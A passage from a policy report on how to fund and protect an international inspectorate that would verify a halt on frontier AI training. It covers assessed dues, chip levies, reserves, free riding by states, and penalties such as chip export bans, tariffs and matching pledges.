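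| Shock | Dues on states | Levy on installed chips | National programmes and donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A large payer withholds** | Serious: the inspectorate may lose 22% of its income | Mild if one firm refuses, but very serious if the American government tells its firms to stop | That country's checks stop, while other countries' continue |
| **AI revenue collapses** | Little direct effect | Surviving firms pay more per chip, and some bills go unpaid | Little effect on agencies, but companies may donate less |
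| **A government changes** | The debt remains, but the new government may refuse to pay it | Payments continue unless the new government intervenes | The new government can end the programme in its next budget, or try to do so sooner |
| **A state leaves the agreement** | Its dues end, and so do inspections there | Its firms stop paying, and inspections there end | Every country keeps its own programme but loses access to the state that left |

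A country still owes its dues after a change of government, but the new leaders may feel little responsibility for them. The Biden administration left office without paying U.S. dues to the U.N. for the second half of 2024, and the Trump administration then refused to pay at all, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026). In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies.

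If the United States left an AI agreement, dues on the UN scale would fall by 22%, but about 70% of the chips that needed inspection would be outside the agreement, so the inspectorate might have more money than its remaining work required. The more serious consequence would be the loss of the halt itself, since China would be unlikely to keep complying. If a smaller state left, the others could easily replace its dues, but their intelligence agencies would have to watch its data centres more closely.

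### Which protections have worked

Majority voting has the clearest record, because it kept the OPCW's budget alive in 2019 against the open opposition of Russia and China.

Reserves have covered funding gaps only temporarily. The OPCW used its reserve to keep operating for part of 2026, and the UN has used up both of its main reserves. Neither organization had enough to outlast a large contributor's missed payments. A new AI inspectorate should probably hold at least three months' spending in reserve, which would be $57 million in the low case. It would also need a rule for refilling the reserve, which would otherwise protect it only once.

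Caps on each payer's share have not prevented crises. The UN and the International Labour Organization each depend on the United States for 22% of their core funding, and both are in serious financial trouble. The IAEA found that two large payers can do twice the harm when both are late at once. A reserve should therefore be large enough to cover late payments from the two biggest payers in the same year, even if it cannot cover a refusal by both to pay.

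Taking away the votes of countries that fall behind on their dues has worked unevenly. Venezuela lost its vote in the UN General Assembly while it owed $38 million. The United States owed nearly sixty times as much in January 2026 but kept its vote, because its debt went back only to late 2024 and a country loses its vote only when it owes at least two years of dues. Russia has proposed that the UN also limit hiring and contracts from countries that are far behind, according to PassBlue. Such limits could have more effect at an AI inspectorate that was buying $1 billion of monitoring devices, although they would cause difficulty if the best supplier were in the country that had not paid.

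Interest on arrears looks weak by comparison. At 5% a year, a member that paid $50 million six months late would owe an extra $1.25 million. That charge might encourage a finance ministry to pay sooner, but a government that refuses to pay its dues will probably refuse to pay the interest too.

Multi-year appropriations would help with shutdowns and with pocket rescissions, which depend on money expiring at the end of the year. They would not stop a president from holding the money back. Transferring several years of American dues to the inspectorate when the halt began would be safer, because a later government could not easily take the money back. Two years of dues would cost about $101 million in the low case. Congress might reasonably want a refund of anything unspent if the halt ended early.

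Earmarked income has worked best when it never entered a national treasury, as with the oil-spill funds and the UN inspectors in Iraq. Money within a government's reach is much less secure, as Jamaica's housing fund shows. Even if AI companies paid the verifier directly, it would need a separate reserve in case a government ordered the companies to stop paying.

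## Who could free ride, and what would stop them

A government can avoid paying for verification without falling behind on its dues by staying out of the agreement, bargaining for a tiny share of the costs, or waiting for another country to develop the tools. Economists have studied free riding since the 1960s, mostly in military alliances, and their work helps predict which states would try it and which parts of verification would be underfunded.

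### Why shared goods get too little money

The economist Mancur Olson set out the problem in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Anyone who contributes to a shared good pays the full cost of their contribution but gets only part of the benefit. In a very large group, each member's share of the benefit is usually so small that nobody pays voluntarily, which is why states collect taxes and trade unions make membership compulsory. In a small group, a member with a large stake may gain enough to pay even if nobody else does. But that member will spend too little, because it ignores how much the others would benefit from further spending.

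Olson and Zeckhauser applied this to states in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same price. Alone, Big would buy ten divisions and Little would buy four. As allies, whatever either one buys protects both. Big's ten divisions already give Little more protection than it would have paid for, so Little buys none and Big pays for everything. In practice Little might spend some of what it saved on extra defence, but it would still pay less than its share.

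The evidence at the time fitted this fairly well. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). Countries with larger economies also paid a larger share of what they owed the UN in 1961.

The United States and China accounted for about 88% of what members owed the UN's regular budget in April 2026, so the large payers now look worse there. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory describes a state that wants the good and hopes others will pay for it, whereas a large payer may withhold money to get something in return. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of the United States, which withheld UN dues to negotiate a lower rate. Its share of the regular budget fell from 25% in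 2000 to 22% in 2001.

States tend to free ride less when they are frightened. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew, and Olson and Zeckhauser think that alliances in such danger do not necessarily share costs unevenly. If governments agreed to a halt in a moment of alarm, they might be unusually generous at first. They would be wise to fix each state's share before the alarm fades.

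Distrust also discourages free riding. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies who are suspicious of each other maintain larger forces, because those forces also serve their own purposes. The United States and China would have a similar reason to pay for checks on each other, whatever other countries did. But much of that money would probably go to their own agencies, leaving the shared inspectorate underfunded.

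### Best effort, total effort and weakest effort

How much harm free riding does depends on how the parties' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) compares three kinds of good. For a *best-shot* good, only the largest single effort counts. For a *summation* good, all the efforts add up. For a *weakest-link* good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest effort provides, as with a sea wall that each village builds along its own stretch of coast.

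Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods are undersupplied less than summation goods, and best-shot goods more. With a weakest-link good such as a shared flood wall, a village that neglects its stretch floods itself along with its neighbours, who can't make up for the neglect. With a best-shot good, everyone hopes that somebody else will make the one effort that counts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported the same order in laboratory experiments.

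Research on verification is mostly a best-shot good, because one working network tap could serve every country. Barrett expects a country to pay for such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The polio vaccines, which American researchers developed with private American money, met that condition for the United States, and the rest of the world then used them. A $30 million programme like the one Ammann and Dalrymple propose should meet it for at least a dozen governments, so somebody will probably pay eventually, but each also has an excuse to wait. Where no single country gains enough to pay alone, as with CERN, governments have to agree to share the cost.

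How much the inspectorate can do depends on its total funding. A million dollars from Norway pays for as many inspectors as a million from the United States, so any state can hope that the others will cover its share.

The monitoring network is closest to a weakest-link good. If devices covered 99% of the world's 20 million chips, the other 200,000 would still be twice Fithian's estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. Those chips could train a frontier model if they were in one place, but they would be much less useful scattered over a thousand rooms, unless developers got better at training a model across many distant sites.

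The same reasoning applies to membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Weakest-link goods have a funding problem when some members cannot afford to do their part. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, including some of the poorest. Foreign governments provided about $98 million to help. By Barrett's figures, the end of smallpox was worth $150 million a year to the United States, which could therefore have paid the full $98 million and recovered it in eight months. Yet voluntary contributions only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett suspects that governments did not understand how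 much they stood to gain. An AI verifier should probably tell each government how much it could lose from a gap in a poor country's monitoring, as well as how much the world would gain from closing the gap.

### Where the classification breaks down

A best-shot good helps everyone only if everyone is willing to use it, and China might well refuse the best American network tap. The programme would then have to rely on the best tool that both sides accept, so either side's distrust could hold back the whole programme. A country that waited for its rival's research might save $30 million but end up with a device it was afraid to use.

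Total contributions are also a misleading measure of what the inspectorate can do. Money cannot get inspectors into a country that refuses them, and while specialists are so scarce, another $50 million may not be enough to hire many more.

Other states can pay for a host country's monitoring devices, but only the host can let technicians into the building. Funding the network is therefore closer to a summation good, and states are tempted to leave it to others. Hirshleifer's more hopeful result applies mainly to granting access, and only for states that want the halt to succeed.

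### Two large states and ten small ones

An example with invented numbers shows how different rules change who pays. The numbers represent what each government would be willing to pay, which could be far less than the halt is worth to its people.

States can buy inspection in blocks that each cost $100 million a year. Each block is worth less than the one before, because inspectors visit the most important sites first. The first six are worth $400 million, $240 million, $200 million, $160 million, $120 million and $80 million to the whole group. State A gets 40% of the benefit, state B gets 20%, and ten small states get 4% each. Together, the states should buy five blocks, since the sixth costs more than it is worth.

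If each state decides alone, A buys the first block, which is worth $160 million to it, but not the second, which is worth only $96 million to it. No other state buys anything.

Now suppose A offers to pay two dollars towards further blocks for every dollar B pays. The second block would cost B about $33 million and is worth $48 million to it, so B accepts. They also buy the third, but they stop there because the fourth is worth slightly less to each of them than it would cost them.

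Suppose instead that a minimum-participation rule lets the agreement take effect only if A, B and at least five small states join, and that members divide the cost in proportion to their benefits. These seven get 80% of the benefit and buy four blocks. Each small member pays $20 million for a benefit of $40 million, a net gain of $20 million. If one of them left, the agreement would lapse and that state would get only $16 million, from A's single block, so it stays. The other five small states get the full $40 million and pay nothing.

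| Arrangement | Yearly budget | A pays | B pays | Small states pay in total | A's net gain | B's net gain | Net gain of each small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state decides alone | $100m | $100m | Nothing | Nothing | $60m | $80m | $16m |
| A matches B two to one | $300m | $233m | $67m | Nothing | $103m | $101m | $34m |
| A, B and five small states | $400m | $200m | $100m | $100m | $200m | $100m | $20m if it pays, $40m if it does not |
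| All twelve share the cost | $500m | $200m | $100m | $200m | $248m | $124m | $25m |

When each state decides alone, B gains more than A, even though B values inspection half as much. The budget grows with each rule that brings in more payers, because the group deciding whether to buy another block then takes more of the total benefit into account.

Requiring all twelve states to join would do little to stop a small state from free riding, because the other eleven would still gain by going ahead without it, and it would know that. A minimum of seven has the same weakness, since six members would rather amend the agreement than lose it. A rule that names particular states has the opposite problem, because members cannot go ahead without them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states it names have not ratified it.

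The example leaves out the rivalry between the United States and China. Each would rather hire its own inspectors than rely on the other's, so between them wasteful duplication seems a bigger risk than free riding.

### Dues as a built-in match

Assessed contributions already work like a matching scheme. A state that owes 10% of the budget gets ten dollars of inspection for every dollar it pays, so it has much more reason to support a larger budget than if it had to buy inspection alone. NATO used fixed percentages to pay for shared infrastructure such as pipelines and supply depots. Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger economies spent a smaller percentage of their income on this infrastructure than smaller ones did, the reverse of the pattern for defence as a whole. Part of the explanation may be that the facilities were in continental Europe and came to belong to their host countries.

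In theory, if each state's share of the cost matched its share of the benefit, all of them would want the same budget, and that budget would be right for the group. In the example, all twelve would vote for five blocks. The frozen budgets of the IAEA and the CTBTO show that states do not agree so easily in practice. Large payers may think their share of the cost exceeds their share of the benefit, and finance ministries tend to consider the cost before the benefit.

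Barrett also makes a psychological argument for dues. In experiments, people often pay what they consider a fair share if they expect others to do the same, but refuse if they expect others not to pay, even when refusing hurts them. Agreeing on dues in advance gives members some reassurance that others will contribute, as long as members pay them.

### The likely free riders

States with few chips have the simplest reason not to pay, because they would share in any safety from the halt and their refusal would not stop the inspections. A single refusal would hardly matter, but the countries outside the ten largest entries together owed $161 million in the earlier division of a $500 million budget by the UN scale. The MIRI draft removes the temptation by charging them nothing, but it gives up that money.

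States that host data centres for foreign companies are a more serious concern because the verifier needs their permission to inspect. A host could admit inspectors but refuse to pay for them, or demand payment for admitting them. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced a similar problem with developing countries. In 1990 its members agreed to compensate those countries for the extra cost of complying. The fund they set up had raised $1.6 billion by the mid-2000s, and Barrett reports no substantial problem with non-payment. A poor host might deserve similar help with the cost of inspections, but a rich one that earns a good income from its data centres would not.

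Firms could move their chips to a country without a levy, but a levy of $21.50 per chip a year would not alone make this worthwhile, because leaving a chip idle for two days during the move would cost more. A firm is more likely to move to escape the monitoring. Fishing treaties have struggled with this kind of evasion, because owners of tuna boats can register them in countries that ignore the quotas. The better the treaty protects the fish, the more these boats can catch. A strict halt would likewise make an unmonitored data centre more valuable.

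A government that waits for a rival's research risks entering the halt without any tool that both accept. This could happen if China waits for American tools while the United States expects China to do its own work. Waiting makes more sense for Britain or Japan, which could contribute more cheaply by trying to break the devices that others build. Several teams of attackers will probably find more weaknesses than one, so this part of the research is closer to a summation good.

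### Chips only for states that pay

The strongest threat is to stop selling AI chips to a state that does not pay. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that comply with international inspection could import the most advanced chips. He does not make payment a condition, but members could add it. Enforcement should be easier than for nuclear goods. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

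Barrett says a threat of this kind has to hurt the state that misbehaves, and the states making it have to be better off carrying it out than backing down. A chip ban meets the first condition for most countries, especially during a long halt in which they still wanted new chips to run existing models.

Refusing to sell chips to a state that hasn't paid for verification could cost the industry more than the state owes. If a state owed $5 million and wanted 1,000 chips at about $31,000 each, chipmakers would lose about $31 million in revenue. They would lobby against the refusal, and the buyer might turn to smugglers. It would be better to require exporters to check before each shipment that the buyer's government has paid, so that the state can settle its debt and get its chips the same week.

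The threat of a chip ban is weakest against the two states that would owe the most, the United States and China. A ban would not work on the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. China makes some of its own chips and has already had to cope with American export controls.

### Votes, services and border charges

The threat of losing a vote does not always make states pay. According to Barrett, 30 states had lost their UN votes in May 1999. The verifier could also give its detailed findings only to members that pay, and a summary to the rest. This would cost almost nothing, but a government that sees only a summary has less reason to believe that its neighbours are complying.

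Tariffs on imports from non-payers would hurt more. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members put a tariff on imports from countries outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that Nordhaus assumes outsiders would promise not to retaliate, and that such a promise would not be believable. If outsiders can retaliate, a country gains by joining only once enough others have joined. With too few members, the club may fall apart and leave them in a trade dispute.

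Barrett and Dannenberg ran a laboratory game in which groups could link trade to contributions to a shared good. Groups tried the link more often when any one player could impose it, but they also failed more often. They did better overall when the link took effect only after a large enough majority had voted for it, although they tried it less. The Montreal Protocol likewise banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. It took effect only once it had at least 11 members that together used two-thirds of those chemicals, by which point staying out was expensive.

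The comparison suggests that a minimum-participation rule works best alongside a penalty that gets stronger as more states join. But a general tariff is out of proportion to unpaid verification dues. If a tariff cost a country 1% of $10 billion in exports, the country would lose $100 million over a debt of perhaps $5 million. That threat is better reserved for countries that refuse inspection.

### Matching and payment in kind

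Matching pledges reward payment, so they carry less risk of retaliation than tariffs or chip bans. But one late payment can hold up several others. In the example, if B delayed its $67 million, A's matching $133 million would stop too, and the inspectorate would lose two-thirds of its $300 million budget. Matching is therefore safer for equipment purchases that can wait a few months than for salaries. A could also pay its part first and recover the money if B never paid.

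Some states may find it easier to contribute engineers, laboratory time or a test site than cash. This especially suits host countries, which gain jobs and equipment from spending on their own territory. But members have to agree on what each contribution is worth. The UN reimburses countries for peacekeeping troops at standard rates, which exceed the cost of deployment for countries such as Pakistan and fall well short of it for the United States. If an AI inspectorate used a standard rate for chip engineers, it might get many from countries with low salaries and few from California. A host also should not supply the people or instruments that check its own compliance.

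### Why inspectors should keep visiting states that do not pay

Expelling a state that does not pay would harm the other members. Olson and Zeckhauser describe the same problem in alliances, where a large power cannot convincingly threaten to abandon a small ally because losing that ally would strengthen the enemy. Small members therefore often have more bargaining power.

Suppose a country that hosts a million chips at ten large sites refuses to pay $25 million in dues. Withdrawing the inspectors would save the verifier about $5 million a year in salaries and travel, at the low-case rate. But the verifier could then no longer monitor ten times as many chips as GPT-6 Astra needed, and satellites could not replace the inspectors. The other members would do much better to cover the missing $25 million, which is 5% of a $500 million budget.

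Inspections should therefore continue whether or not the host pays, and penalties should take away only things that the halt can do without, such as votes, senior posts and purchasing contracts. Refusing to sell new chips is riskier, because a host might expel the inspectors in return. This threat is safest against states with few chips, whose dues are usually small, and most dangerous against large hosts. For large hosts, billing the foreign companies that own the chips seems better, because those companies' own governments can make them pay.

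The hosts will know that the inspectors will never leave, so some will probably pay late or not at all. The members should budget for late and missing payments as a cost of keeping the network complete.

Withholding money to change how long the halt lasts differs from free riding, because a free rider wants verification to succeed at others' expense. A government eager to resume training might underfund the inspectorate until its rivals lost confidence in the halt, while one that wanted a longer halt might block research on the tools needed to check limited training. Matching pledges would make this worse, because each dollar such a government withheld would also reduce what other countries contributed.
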